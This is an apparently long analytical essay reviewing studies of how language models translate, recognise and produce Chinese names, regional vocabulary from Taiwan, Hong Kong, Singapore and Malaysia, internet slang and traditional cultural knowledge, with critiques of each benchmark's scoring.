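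This makes the Gemini result look like an artefact of the scoring. Abubakar and colleagues list the language as "Chinese" and do not report asking for Traditional characters. A model asked only for Chinese will usually write Simplified, and its answer then counts as correct only if the name looks the same in both scripts. Suppose that a third of characters differ between the scripts. A three-character name would then look the same about 30% of the time, and a four-character name about 20%. If Gemini knew 35% of the names in Chinese, as it did in Japanese, it would score between 7% and 10%, which is consistent with its actual score of 8.5%.

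That estimate assumes what share of characters differ between the two scripts, and it treats the characters in a name as independent, which they aren't. Converting Gemini's answers to Traditional and rescoring them would give better evidence. Still, by this estimate, the script alone could produce a score this low. The Zero team's model scored almost the same, 8.4, but scored normally in Japanese and Korean, which fits this explanation.

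GPT-4o-mini's unaided score may also be too low. When names were supplied, it lost a fifth of those it would otherwise have got right because they were in the wrong script. If it lost the same share without help, correcting for this would raise its score from 32 to about 40, well above its Japanese score. But the unaided loss may have been smaller, because some of the Simplified names it gave when names were supplied may have come from Wikidata rather than from the model.

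After conversion, a gap of about 10 points between Chinese and Japanese remains, and it probably doesn't come from the models either. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4, two Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1, which Chen also tested, all score between 80.5 and 81.5 in Chinese when they have the names and the script is right. Models of such different sizes and origins would be unlikely to score so similarly unless something outside them limited their scores.

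Chen blames Wikidata, which inconsistently files Traditional Chinese names under several labels, some for Taiwan, some for Traditional script in general, some for Cantonese and some just for "Chinese". Chen also found that Wikidata's names differ systematically from the ones the translators accepted, and that many entities in the test have no entry in the target language. These findings don't show that the accepted names contradict one another, and where Wikidata and the accepted names disagree, either could be wrong.

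Converting the script can't fix this kind of mismatch, as the *Shawshank* titles show. Chen tried two ways of getting Traditional names from Wikidata. One system used the Taiwanese label, or the general Chinese label if there was no Taiwanese one, and scored 81.3. The other used a conversion program and scored 81.1.

The very low Chinese scores are therefore mostly an effect of the script. The remaining weakness is common to all the languages. Without help, the models of early 2025 got fewer than half of these names right in most of them. The script problem still matters for users in Taiwan, because readers will notice if a model answers in the wrong characters or mixes simplified and traditional ones.

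### Finding the right entity

The systems in the last table were given the Wikidata entry each sentence was about, which translation software normally has to identify itself. Xu used a program called ReLiK to find names in the English sentences and link them to Wikidata. Averaged over the ten languages, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.7 without help, 72.4 with the entries found by ReLiK and 85.1 with the correct entries. Automatic linking achieved about three quarters of the gain from using the correct entries. Xu attributes 15% to 20% of the remaining translation errors to wrong links.

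KG-MT, the method in the 2024 paper by Conia and colleagues, does this search by meaning. It turns the sentence and each Wikidata entry's name and description into lists of numbers, then picks up to three entries whose numbers are closest to the sentence's. It adds pairs of English and translated names to the text and also feeds the entries' numbers into the translation model. The training data for the search model includes wrong entries with the same name as the right one, so the model has to learn to use the context to tell which is meant. The search ranked the right entry first 85.9% of the time.

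KG-MT raised NLLB-200's average M-ETA from 17.9 to 41.1, compared with 25.3 for GPT-4. Chinese was the only one of the ten languages in which it did not beat GPT-4, with its best version scoring 13.5 to GPT-4's 19.9. The method's training set had no Chinese examples, but it had no Korean, Thai or Turkish ones either, and KG-MT beat GPT-4 easily in those languages. A script mismatch may again be part of the reason, but this is uncertain because the 2024 paper describes its references as Simplified.

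Völker and colleagues showed that a much simpler search works nearly as well. Their system, SALT, takes every run of up to 15 words in the sentence and looks for an identical name in Wikidata. It prefers longer matches, so it chooses "The Lord of the Rings" over "Rings". The first result was the right entity 83% of the time, but only 72% of first results also had the name that the translators had used. Even when the researchers supplied the correct entry, its name matched the translators' choice only 84% of the time. They treat 84% as a ceiling on M-ETA, but the winning team averaged 89.1, presumably because the contest accepts several names for many entities.

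SALT's main problem in Chinese was that it too often had the wrong Chinese form of a name, even when it had identified the right entity. A version that used GPT-4o-mini to choose between the candidates scored 54.6, while one that started from the correct Wikidata number scored 51.0. In Japanese, by contrast, starting from the correct number raised the score from 79.9 to 83.3.

### Telling people with the same name apart

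When two entries match equally well, SALT chooses the one with the longer editing history, on the assumption that it is better known. This rule is sensible for novels and films but works badly for people, because a program that follows it will identify every Zhang Wei in an English article as the most famous one.

Library catalogues and databases of research papers have the same difficulty with authors, since many journals print only the pinyin. If three researchers called Wei Zhang each have 10 papers, the 30 papers form 435 pairs, of which only 135 are by the same person. A program that assumes identical spellings mean the same person will link all 435 pairs, and 69% of those links will be false. Requiring the same employer as well would remove many false links but also split the record of anyone who had changed jobs. Co-authors, subjects and email addresses help, and the characters help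 more if the paper prints them, although very many people share the name 张伟.

Finding names in Chinese text is a separate task because Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words. In entity-aligned translation, a language model first translates the sentence into English while tracking which Chinese characters each English name came from. A program trained on English can then mark the names in the translation, and the marks are transferred to the matching Chinese characters. This method makes use of the large supply of English training examples, but translation errors carry through to the marked names. If the model mistranslates the Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge as Mayor Jiang Daqiao, the program will mark a person who doesn't exist.

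The limits of matching names by spelling are especially clear in records of the Mongol Empire, which survive in Chinese, Persian, Mongolian and other languages. Temür, from the Mongolian word for iron, was a common name, shared by the emperor 铁穆耳 and the later conqueror 帖木儿, known in English as Tamerlane. A program that reduced both names to their sound would merge these two men, who ruled different states at different times. Yet 忽必烈 and 元世祖, which have no character or sound in common, are both Kublai Khan. The first is his personal name and the second is the title he received after his death. A historian or a model needs dates, offices and relatives as well as names to decide whether two records concern one person.

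## Do models follow the words and naming customs of each Chinese-speaking region?

Models follow some regions' usage much better than others', and they tend to default to mainland words. In tests that ended in May 2025, ten of eleven models gave the right local word more often when the question was in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. In a newer test, eleven models averaged 61% on Taiwanese expressions but only 32% on Singaporean ones. But when asked to pick an employee by name alone, most models in the older test favored Taiwanese names. Models can also score low because the prompt leaves out the rules. On one task, GPT-5.5's score rose from 56 to 95 once the prompt spelled them out.

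### How Chinese names are built

A full Chinese name puts the surname first, so Mao is the surname of 毛泽东 (Mao Zedong). Most surnames have one character, but a few have two, such as 欧阳 (Ouyang). Given names have one or two. That allows four shapes of name, and *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese* uses them to find names in running text. For a one-character surname F and a two-character given name G₁G₂, its program multiplies five estimates:

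P(F G₁ G₂) = P(any name) × P(F as surname) × P(G₁ first) × P(G₂ second) × P(this shape)

The formula treats the two characters of the given name as independent, but parents usually choose them together. The characters of 建国 mean "build" and "nation", and the name's meaning depends on both. For characters missing from its list of names, the program estimates from the radical, the part of a character that often hints at its meaning. A character with the jade radical is a plausible choice for a child's name, while one with the sickness radical is not.

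Some families also use one character in the names of a whole generation. Mao Zedong (毛泽东) shared 泽 with his brothers 毛泽民 and 毛泽覃. Educated men in imperial China took a second name as adults, called a courtesy name. Their peers used it, and it was often related to the first name in meaning. The strategist 诸葛亮 (Zhuge Liang) had the courtesy name 孔明 (Kongming), and both 亮 and 明 mean "bright". The "Kai-shek" in Chiang Kai-shek is also a courtesy name.

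Parents also have to check how the full name sounds. For example, 杜子腾 looks respectable in writing but sounds like 肚子疼, "stomach ache". Parents traditionally avoid characters from their elders' names, so naming a boy after his grandfather, a compliment in English-speaking families, would be disrespectful.

### What people weigh when they choose a name

In early 2025, when the United States seemed about to ban TikTok, many of its users joined the Chinese platform RedNote and posted requests for a Chinese name. For *Tower of Babel in Cross-Cultural Communication*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 70,614 comments on 318 of these posts and sorted 62,461 suggested names by the source of their meaning.

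| Source of meaning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese culture | 40.7% | 李富贵, surname Li plus "wealth and rank" |
| Chinese internet culture | 29.9% | 张艺兴, the name of a pop singer |
| Foreign culture | 15.8% | 蒙娜丽莎, Mona Lisa |
| Chinese social types | 13.6% | 狗蛋, "dog egg", a rustic nickname |

Suggestions were based on sound less often. Where the newcomer had given a foreign name, about 30% of the suggestions imitated its sound, and half of those matched only part of it. 戴嘉诩 (*Dài Jiāxǔ*), for Daniel, echoes the first syllable and adds characters for excellence and praise. A few people translated the name instead, suggesting 余烬 ("embers") for a user called Ash. About a fifth of the suggestions for people who had posted a photo referred to their appearance.

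Feng and colleagues conclude that meaning dominates, since 64% of the names used neither sound nor looks. Their method partly guarantees this result, because they gave every name a category of meaning but counted sound and looks only where they found a link. Most comments also gave no reason for the name, so DeepSeek-V3 wrote one, and reviewers accepted 95% of its explanations in a sample. The commenters were naming strangers, often as a joke, and few would give their own child a name like 狗蛋. The percentages therefore describe the associations that Chinese speakers draw on, but they are weak evidence of how parents choose names.

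The models had trouble with the jokes. Chinese readers recognise 齐德龙 as a play on 齐德隆咚锵, a phrase from a well-known comedy sketch. The model missed this and took 齐 as an ordinary surname and the rest as a wish for virtue and good fortune, which would be a sensible reading of a real name.

### Names that models invent

There is little evidence on the Chinese names that models make up for characters or personas, and no published study seems to have counted them. Work on other languages suggests looking first for repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, two characters drawn at random from the same set of stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning the most overused names led the models to repeat other names instead, and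 more than halved the share of names that real people have.

The program keeps only the first given name, converts it to lower case and removes accents. These steps suit European languages, but in Chinese the surname comes first and no space separates it from the given name. Banning names might also do more harm in Chinese, where a model could avoid the banned names by combining two characters that no parent would put together.

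*The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that models invent sets of names that recur together, and that these sets differ between model families and versions. According to 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing*, users noticed that ChatGPT often calls an invented software developer Marcus Chen, a name with a Chinese surname. That is an English-language habit, and it doesn't show what the same model would call a developer in a Chinese story. A proper study would have to check both how often names repeat and whether they suit a character's age and region. A man called 建国, for example, was probably born around 1949, when the People's Republic was founded.

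### Mainland words in Traditional characters

Mainland China and Taiwan often use different words for the same thing. A computer mouse is 鼠标 in mainland China and 滑鼠 in Taiwan, and a pineapple is 菠萝 or 鳳梨. As with film titles, converting simplified characters to traditional ones doesn't help, because it turns 菠萝 into 菠蘿, and people in Taiwan say 鳳梨.

Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, built a test called SC-TC-Bench from 110 pairs of mainland and Taiwanese words for the same thing. They took the pairs from a 2014 book of cross-strait vocabulary and had native speakers check them. They gave models a definition, written in either Simplified or Traditional characters, and asked them to name the thing in one word. An answer is correct if it is the mainland word for a Simplified prompt or the Taiwanese word for a Traditional one. It is misaligned if it is the other region's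 word, even if converted to the prompt's script, and any other answer is wrong.

The 11 models fall into three groups by the main language of their training text, as Lyu and colleagues judged it:

- English: GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 in two sizes, and DeepSeek-R1, although its developer is Chinese
- Simplified Chinese: Qwen-1.5, ChatGLM-2 and Baichuan-2
- Traditional Chinese: Breeze and Taiwan-LLM

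Ten of the 11 models gave significantly more correct answers in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional, while Breeze did about equally well in both. All 11, including the two made for Traditional Chinese, gave the other region's word more often in Traditional. The researchers asked for each term 15 times and counted it as misaligned if the other region's word came up at least three times. The average model misaligned 37.5 of the 110 terms in Traditional and 4.4 in Simplified.

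GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised items about equally well in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, with similar numbers of wrong answers in each, but they used the mainland words even in Traditional. DeepSeek-R1 was among the best at recognising items, yet it used the wrong region's word at least once for 72 terms, compared with 16 for Breeze. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, OpenAI's models improved in Simplified but not in Traditional, so GPT-4o had the larger gap between the two scripts.

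The 15 repetitions make the results look more precise than they are. Most models answered the same way each time, and, as with the repeated runs of BrainBench, the repetitions show little about how the models would do on other items. The average difference of 33 misaligned terms is much too large for this to matter, but small differences between models are not very reliable.

A more serious problem is what the test counts as misaligned. The prompt never mentions Taiwan, so the script is the only clue to where the user lives, and Hong Kong also uses Traditional characters. The test marks 菠蘿 (pineapple) as a mainland word, but people in Hong Kong use it too. Many of the definitions also came from mainland reference books, and a program converted them to Traditional characters. Three Taiwanese reviewers found the wording normal, but it may still have nudged the models towards mainland vocabulary.

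To test whether training text could explain the errors, Lyu and colleagues counted the terms in nine public text collections, since most developers don't disclose their own. Mainland words appear in Traditional text far more often than Taiwanese words appear in Simplified text. In pages from Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia, the average mainland term appeared in 71 records and its Taiwanese counterpart in 1.4. In Traditional Chinese Wikipedia pages, the average was 18 for mainland terms and 27 for Taiwanese ones. For the terms that models most often misaligned, the mainland word was relatively common even in Traditional collections. A model trained on such text is exposed to mainland words in both scripts, which would explain why even the Taiwanese models make errors. The counts show only a correlation, though, and nobody retrained a model on more Taiwanese text to see whether the errors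 stopped.

### Choosing an employee by name

The second half of SC-TC-Bench gives a model the names of 20 employees, says they are equally able, and asks it to pick the one whose name suggests the best qualifications. Ten of the names are common in mainland China and written in Simplified characters, and the other ten are common in Taiwan and written in Traditional characters. The researchers shuffled the order of the names and gave each model 18,000 of these prompts in each of English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. The sensible response is to decline to choose, but a model that chose without regional bias would pick a mainland name half the time.

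Most models chose a name, and most chose Taiwanese names more than half the time, whatever the language of the prompt. The five names GPT-4o chose most often were all Taiwanese in each of the three languages. ChatGLM-2 leaned towards mainland names in all three, and Taiwan-LLM did so when the prompt was in English or Simplified Chinese. Breeze failed to give a usable answer to 81% of the prompts in Simplified Chinese, usually replying that it had too little information.

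Lyu and colleagues tested possible causes of the preference for Taiwanese names one at a time. Popularity made little difference. The preference remained when the researchers matched names by how common they were in each region, and most models' choices had no clear link to how often a name appears online. Gender explained a little of the preference. Nearly all the models chose men's names more often, and the Taiwanese list had more of them, but most models still chose Taiwanese names more often when each list had equal numbers of men's and women's names.

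Particular characters mattered more. The researchers paired names that had the same given name but different surnames, and measured which surname each model rated as more likely to go with the given name. The models tended to choose the employee with that surname, and most rated Taiwanese surnames as more likely. Baichuan-2 and Qwen-1.5 sometimes explained their choices, calling people talented or wise because their names contained characters such as 俊 ("talented, handsome") and 宇 ("universe"). Neither character appears in any of the mainland names on the list.

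That absence suggests the lists differ in more than region. Parents in mainland China also use 俊, and the best-known person named 王俊凱, one of the "Taiwanese" names GPT-4o favoured most, is a mainland pop singer. The mainland list came from a 2013 report on the most common names in the whole population, and includes many that suggest someone born in the mid-twentieth century, such as 李建国 and 李桂花 (Li Guihua, "osmanthus flower"). Some models may have favoured names that sound younger and better educated, and might have done so even if both lists had come from Shanghai. Matching names by popularity doesn't remove differences in the age and education they suggest.

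The last experiment compared scripts directly. Only three names were on both lists in visibly different characters, so the researchers offered the models just those three, each in both scripts. Most models now preferred the Simplified version. If a preference for Traditional script had caused the original result, they should have chosen the Traditional version, so the particular characters used in the names are the better explanation. Lyu and colleagues also suspect tokenisation, because most models split a name into more tokens in Traditional script, but they did not test whether a different split would change the choice.

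### Five regions and newer models

SC-TC-Bench covers two regions and models that are now several generations old. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 later models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on expressions from five regions. Native speakers from each region wrote the 2,607 questions, and three linguists checked them. In one question, a speaker says they loved ordering a cup of 踢球 as a child. The words mean "kick a ball", but in Malaysia and Singapore they can also mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. The model has to identify the reply that shows a misunderstanding, which scolds the speaker for playing football in a coffee shop.

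A question may have more than one right option, and a model gets credit only if it picks every right option and no wrong ones. The table gives some of the models' scores, as the percentage of questions answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | Taiwan | Mainland | Malaysia | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.6 | 81.0 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
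| Qwen3-30B | 75.6 | 69.2 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 36.5 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71.8 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| SEA-LION-27B | 74.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 | 8.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 31.5 |
| People | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

On average, the models scored 29.4 points lower on the Singaporean questions than on the Taiwanese ones. The people who took the test scored only 3.9 points lower, so the Singaporean questions are not much harder in themselves. The average includes some small, weak models, but the gap is 39 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 20 for GPT-5.1. SEA-LION, a model meant for Southeast Asia, did no better on the Singaporean questions than competing models.

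Some of the lowest scores seem to come from a problem with the answer format. A question with three options has seven possible sets of answers, so random guessing would score about 14%. SEA-LION scored 8.5% on Hong Kong, and Google's old Gemma 7B scored 6.3%. Zheng and colleagues found that neither the number of options nor the number of right answers fully explained the regional differences.

Taiwan ranks first in RegioZH but trails in SC-TC-Bench because the two tests measure different skills. RegioZH tests whether a model can interpret a Taiwanese expression it is given, while SC-TC-Bench tests whether it produces the Taiwanese word when a mainland one is also available. A model can interpret 滑鼠 as "computer mouse" and still write 鼠标, just as many Americans understand "lorry" but say "truck".

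Script alone explains little in the newer test. Converting the Taiwanese questions to Simplified characters made almost no difference and, if anything, helped slightly. The same conversion made the models considerably worse on the Hong Kong questions, which are largely in written Cantonese. Zheng and colleagues also measured how far GLM-4's internal representations of Hong Kong sentences lay from those of other regions. The distance was 1.2 in the original Traditional characters, 0.75 in Simplified characters, and 0.11 after people rewrote the sentences in formal standard Chinese. Vocabulary and grammar therefore account for most of what sets Hong Kong apart.

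Models made more mistakes on everyday subjects such as food, transport and social life than on law or health care, where the language is more standardised. On questions from Singapore and Malaysia, they scored better when the text included words from other languages, perhaps because those words helped identify the region. On questions from the mainland and Taiwan, they scored worse when it did. Models often had high confidence in wrong answers. On the Singaporean questions, GLM-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by 66 percentage points on average.

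### Why a restaurant has two different names

Naming customs also appear in restaurant names, which owners write for two audiences at once. *Lost in Translation* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 3,172 Chinese restaurants in the United States and found a Chinese name for 1,722 of them. Three native speakers labelled the names of 884 restaurants using one or more of eight "frames", or kinds of meaning.

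| Frame | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal name | a surname, first name or nickname | Lin's Kitchen |
| Specialty | a dish, ingredient or way of cooking | Peking Duck House |
| Positivity | praise, luck, wealth or royalty | Happy Lamb |
| Culture | a cultural symbol, such as an animal or monument | Panda Express |
| Location | a country, region, city or street | China Garden |
| Ambiance | the setting, or words for home, family and friendship | Friendship BBQ |
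| Creativity | a pun or other wordplay | Wok N' Roll |
| Romanization | Chinese words in Latin letters (English names only) | Hai Di Lao Hot Pot |

Restaurants' English names more often give a location or a specialty, while their Chinese names are more often auspicious and slightly more likely to contain a cultural symbol or suggest an atmosphere. Passers-by need the English name to know what kind of food to expect, whereas Chinese customers already know and can respond to an auspicious phrase. One owner chose an English name to show Americans that the food was Asian, and a Chinese name that referred to regional dishes. Half of this owner's customers were Chinese, and some came in because the mismatch made them curious. Another owner named a restaurant in memory of a daughter and gave it no Chinese name.

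Jiang and colleagues measure the mismatch as the share of frames that the two names don't have in common:

distance = 1 − (frames in both names ÷ frames in either name)

Suppose Lin's Kitchen (personal name, ambiance) had the Chinese name 福满楼, "house full of good fortune" (positivity, ambiance). The names share one of three frames, ambiance, so the distance between them is 0.67. The average distance was 0.59 for restaurants in counties with larger Chinese populations and 0.54 elsewhere. The difference is statistically significant, but place, population and opening date together explain less than 1% of the variation between restaurants. Most of the variation depends on the individual owner, and a model that has only the English name can't infer the Chinese one.

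### Ignorance or an unclear instruction?

Jiang and colleagues also asked four fairly recent models to label the names. Each model got one prompt with only the definition of a frame and another that added rules and examples. The scores are weighted F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and runs from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores for Chinese names under both prompts, with the definition-only prompt first.

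| Frame | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.7-Max | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 55.7 / 95.4 | 64.5 / 94.2 | 62.4 / 94.9 | 84.9 / 96.7 |
| Ambiance | 83.8 / 94.7 | 77.5 / 96.1 | 73.9 / 93.5 | 78.8 / 95.0 |
| Positivity | 88.2 / 92.7 | 86.5 / 92.4 | 81.5 / 88.6 | 85.1 / 90.1 |
| Personal name | 95.4 / 96.0 | 95.1 / 95.0 | 94.1 / 94.2 | 94.7 / 94.8 |

At their best, the models averaged between 94 and 95 across the frames, and the two American models did about as well as the two Chinese ones. When given only the definition, without the researchers' extra rules, GPT-5.5 and both Chinese models did badly on culture. This is probably because "culture" is a vague word, and not because Qwen doesn't know what a dragon means in China. The character 福 ("good fortune") hangs on doors all over China at New Year, so 福满楼 could reasonably be called a cultural name, but under the researchers'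 rules 福 counts as positivity. The extra rules made almost no difference for "personal name", which is a much clearer idea.

The improvement doesn't prove that the models understand the symbols either. A simple program that searched for 22 words, including dragon, panda, bamboo and the names of dynasties, scored 94.8 on culture. A model could score as high by matching names against the examples in its prompt. The experiment does show that a score of 56 was poor evidence that the models lacked knowledge of the symbols.

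Similarly, in the naming study, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in extracting names and reasons from comments rose from 68% with a simple prompt to 92% after Feng and colleagues cleaned the comments, explained the setting and added rules with examples. Many of the early errors, such as treating a user's handle as a suggested name, had nothing to do with culture.

Prompting helped much less with regional expressions. When Zheng and colleagues told five models to answer as an expert, their scores on Singaporean questions rose by 3.8 points on average, less than a tenth of the roughly 43-point gap between the models and people. Asking for structured step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5.1's scores in every region but gave mixed results for the other models. Neither prompt gives the Singaporean meaning of 踢球, so telling a model to answer as an expert can't supply that meaning if the model didn't learn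 it in training.

A more direct check was to have GLM-4 explain the regional terms in the questions. When it had answered a question wrongly, it explained the terms correctly 40% of the time for Singapore and 59% of the time for Taiwan. Missing vocabulary could therefore account for up to about 60% of its errors on Singapore and 40% of those on Taiwan. In the remaining cases, it explained the terms correctly but still misinterpreted the situation.

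Nobody has run the equivalent check on SC-TC-Bench, which would be to add "as people say it in Taiwan" to the question. That would separate the models that don't know 鳳梨 from those that know the word but had no clear reason to use it. Lyu and colleagues reworded their prompts twice and got much the same results, but neither the original prompts nor the new versions mentioned Taiwan.

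## How well do models meet requests that rest on Chinese culture?

For *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for three poems about the Winter Solstice. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 offered Han Hong's "Cold Food Festival" (寒食) and Liu Zongyuan's "River Snow" (江雪). Both are famous Tang dynasty poems, but neither is about the solstice. The Cold Food Festival comes in early April, and Han Hong's poem opens with the word "spring". "River Snow" is set in winter, but it is about an old man fishing alone in the cold. The graders would have accepted any poem about the solstice, such as Du Fu's "Winter Solstice" or Bai Juyi's "Winter Solstice Night in Handan".

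A request for solstice poems contains a cultural requirement, a condition that a model can meet only with knowledge of the culture. GPT-5.1 clearly knew some Tang poems, but it also had to know which day each poem was about and check that the day was the solstice. Its answer alone doesn't show whether it didn't know when the Cold Food Festival falls or knew but didn't check.

The strongest American models generally get most multiple-choice questions about Chinese culture right, but do much worse when they have to write their own answers. Chinese models do better, though they make many of the same kinds of mistakes. When a prompt names no culture, many models still tend to make American or Western assumptions, though this varies by model and topic.

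### Ten models on traditional culture

Liu and colleagues compared six Chinese models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max, Doubao, Wenxin Yiyan 5.0 and Lingguang) with four American ones (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). They switched off web search and extended thinking, so the models had to answer from memory. The 629 questions covered general traditional culture, literary classics, history, opera and music, poetry and prose, and famous historical figures.

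| Question type | Questions | Chinese models' average lead | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 456 | 6.5 points | GPT-5.1, 89.7% | Kimi-K2, 100% |
| Fill in the blank | 144 | 10.7 points | Grok 4, 75.7% | Kimi-K2 and others, 100% |
| Short answer | 29 | 16.4 points | GPT-5.1, 20.7% | Kimi-K2, 82.8% |

The Chinese models' lead grows as the question contains fewer clues. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model only has to recognise it. A fill-in question requires the exact word, and a short-answer question requires the model to decide what to include. According to the paper's discussion, the gap is largest on the fill-in questions, but in its figures the gap is largest on the short answers.

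The American models did worst on literary classics, poetry and famous figures. In the other three categories they got about 7% of questions wrong, slightly more than the Chinese models did. Famous figures were also the weakest category for the Chinese models, with an error rate above 5%.

Models from both countries failed some questions. Half of the ten models couldn't identify the historical figure whom a line of verse compares to the Han dynasty generals Wei Qing and Huo Qubing. GPT-5.1 was the only American model to get this right, and among the Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Lingguang got it wrong. Seven of the ten failed a question on the four great tragedies of Yuan dynasty drama, including all four American models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Wenxin Yiyan. Chinese textbooks give a standard list of these plays, which includes *The Injustice to Dou E* and *The Orphan of Zhao*, so it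 is odd that so many strong models missed it. The wording of the question or the marking may partly explain the result.

### Why the short-answer scores are shaky

There are only 29 short-answer questions, so each is worth 3.4 percentage points. Kimi-K2 got 24 right and GPT-5.1 got 6, a difference too large to put down to chance. The gap between the Chinese and American averages is less certain, because it amounts to fewer than five questions and GPT-5.1 accounts for much of it. If GPT-5.1 had scored 60%, the American average would have risen by nearly 10 points and the gap would have shrunk to about 6.5, the same as on multiple choice.

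The marking may also have lowered some models' scores more than others. Two specialists in Chinese language and literature graded each answer, and a third decided when they disagreed. They were supposed to accept any answer that matched the core of the reference answer. But both graders marked Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong for being too brief when it explained in one sentence that the imperial astronomers compiled the "Imperial Calendar" and the emperor approved and issued it. Grok 4 lost a point on the "eight-legged essay", a set form used in the imperial examinations, for saying that the first Ming emperor promoted it. The reference answer said only that the Ming and Qing examinations required it.

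A model that tends to be brief will lose points under such marking, regardless of its knowledge. The test also encouraged brevity, because the researchers pasted in whole sets of questions at once where a model could take them, with a one-line instruction to give the correct answer. Nobody has rerun the questions that got short answers one at a time with a request for full explanations, which would show how much of GPT-5.1's low score comes from its brevity.

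The multiple-choice and fill-in questions have a different weakness. They come from a public question bank for a 2018 student competition, so any of these models may have been trained on the questions and answers. Kimi-K2 made no errors on 600 questions. Question banks of this size usually contain a few wrong answers, and a model that matches even those has probably been trained on the answer key, though the score could also reflect excellent knowledge. Models trained on more Chinese web pages were more likely to have the bank in their training data, so memorisation could explain part of the Chinese models' lead.

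Even with these caveats, "Cold Food Festival" is the wrong poem for the Winter Solstice. The study is good evidence that recent models make such mistakes, but weak evidence of how often.

### New words and the phrases behind them

Tests of internet slang are harder to pass by memorising old material. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,759 recent Chinese expressions, mostly from slang wikis and similar sites. Many work like small puzzles. The letters *yyds* stand for *yǒngyuǎn de shén* (永远的神, "forever a god"), which is high praise. The number 886 sounds a little like "bye-bye" when read aloud in Mandarin. The pair 彳亍 is the character 行 ("OK") split in two.

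In the first task, the model sees only the expression and has to explain it. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, compares the explanation with a reference definition and marks it right or wrong. Its marks matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 95% of 1,000 answers. The table shows some of the results, in percentages.

| | All expressions | English abbreviations | Pinyin abbreviations | Sound-alike characters |
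|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 67.7 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3 | 79.3 | 58.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 | 74.1 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.7 | 63.8 | 26.0 | 21.2 |
| People | 85.6 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 |

GPT-5.1 trailed Kimi-K2.5 by 29 points on pinyin abbreviations but by only 5 points, or three expressions, on English ones. Chinese speakers use these English abbreviations, such as ACG ("anime, comics, games"), but a model can learn them from English text. A general weakness in Chinese would have lowered both scores, so GPT-5.1 seems mainly to lack knowledge of pinyin abbreviations.

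The human score is slightly too high because the three people who took the test were familiar with internet slang and their sample gave extra weight to the smaller categories. Weighting their scores to match the full list gives about 83%, still 15 points above the best model.

The second task depends on the type of expression. For words with a new meaning, the model has to choose which of four sentences uses the new sense. GPT-5.1 got 96% of these right, although it could explain only 55% of the same words. Some of that difference comes from the design, because a model can pick out the sentence that differs from the others without knowing the slang. For example, 养鱼, "raising fish", can now mean keeping several romantic prospects at once. Three of the sentences for this word are about ponds and farms, and the fourth is about flirting.

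For sound-alikes, numbers and split characters, the model has to write out the original expression. Models sometimes got this wrong even after explaining the expression correctly. 河蟹 ("river crab") is a sarcastic term for censorship because it sounds like 和谐 ("harmony"), an official euphemism. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained this correctly but restored the original as 删除 ("delete"), which fits the meaning but sounds nothing like 河蟹. Kimi-K2.5 explained that 石乐志 stands for 失了智 ("lost one's wits"), then restored it as 失智 ("dementia").

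The prompt for sound-alikes says that the original must sound very similar and have about the same number of characters. Among the sound-alikes that each model had explained correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to restore 24%, Kimi-K2.5 28% and Gemma 3 54%. The models often wrote a phrase with the right meaning instead, but they also copied the slang unchanged or gave an unrelated phrase. As with the solstice poems, the models had relevant knowledge but still broke the stated condition. The scoring accepts only an exact match, so some near misses count as failures. For example, Kimi-K2.5 lost the point for 3Q, a way of writing "thank you", because it answered with 谢谢, the Chinese word for thanks.

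Zhao and colleagues also looked at 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to explain. Each model got between 37% and 50% of them right with one example sentence in the prompt, and between 53% and 67% with three. The researchers concluded that the models often had the knowledge but needed context to use it. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the example sentences could have revealed the meanings of expressions the models didn't know, since a language model wrote them with the definition in front of it.

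### Recognising a concept in a conversation

People rarely name the relevant custom in a real request, so SAGE, the test in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), leaves the cultural concept implicit in a scene, such as a wedding, a film discussion or a food festival. Its 4,530 items, in Chinese and Spanish, are built from 210 concepts, including 缘 (*yuán*), a fated connection that brings people together. The Spanish word *destino* doesn't capture this meaning.

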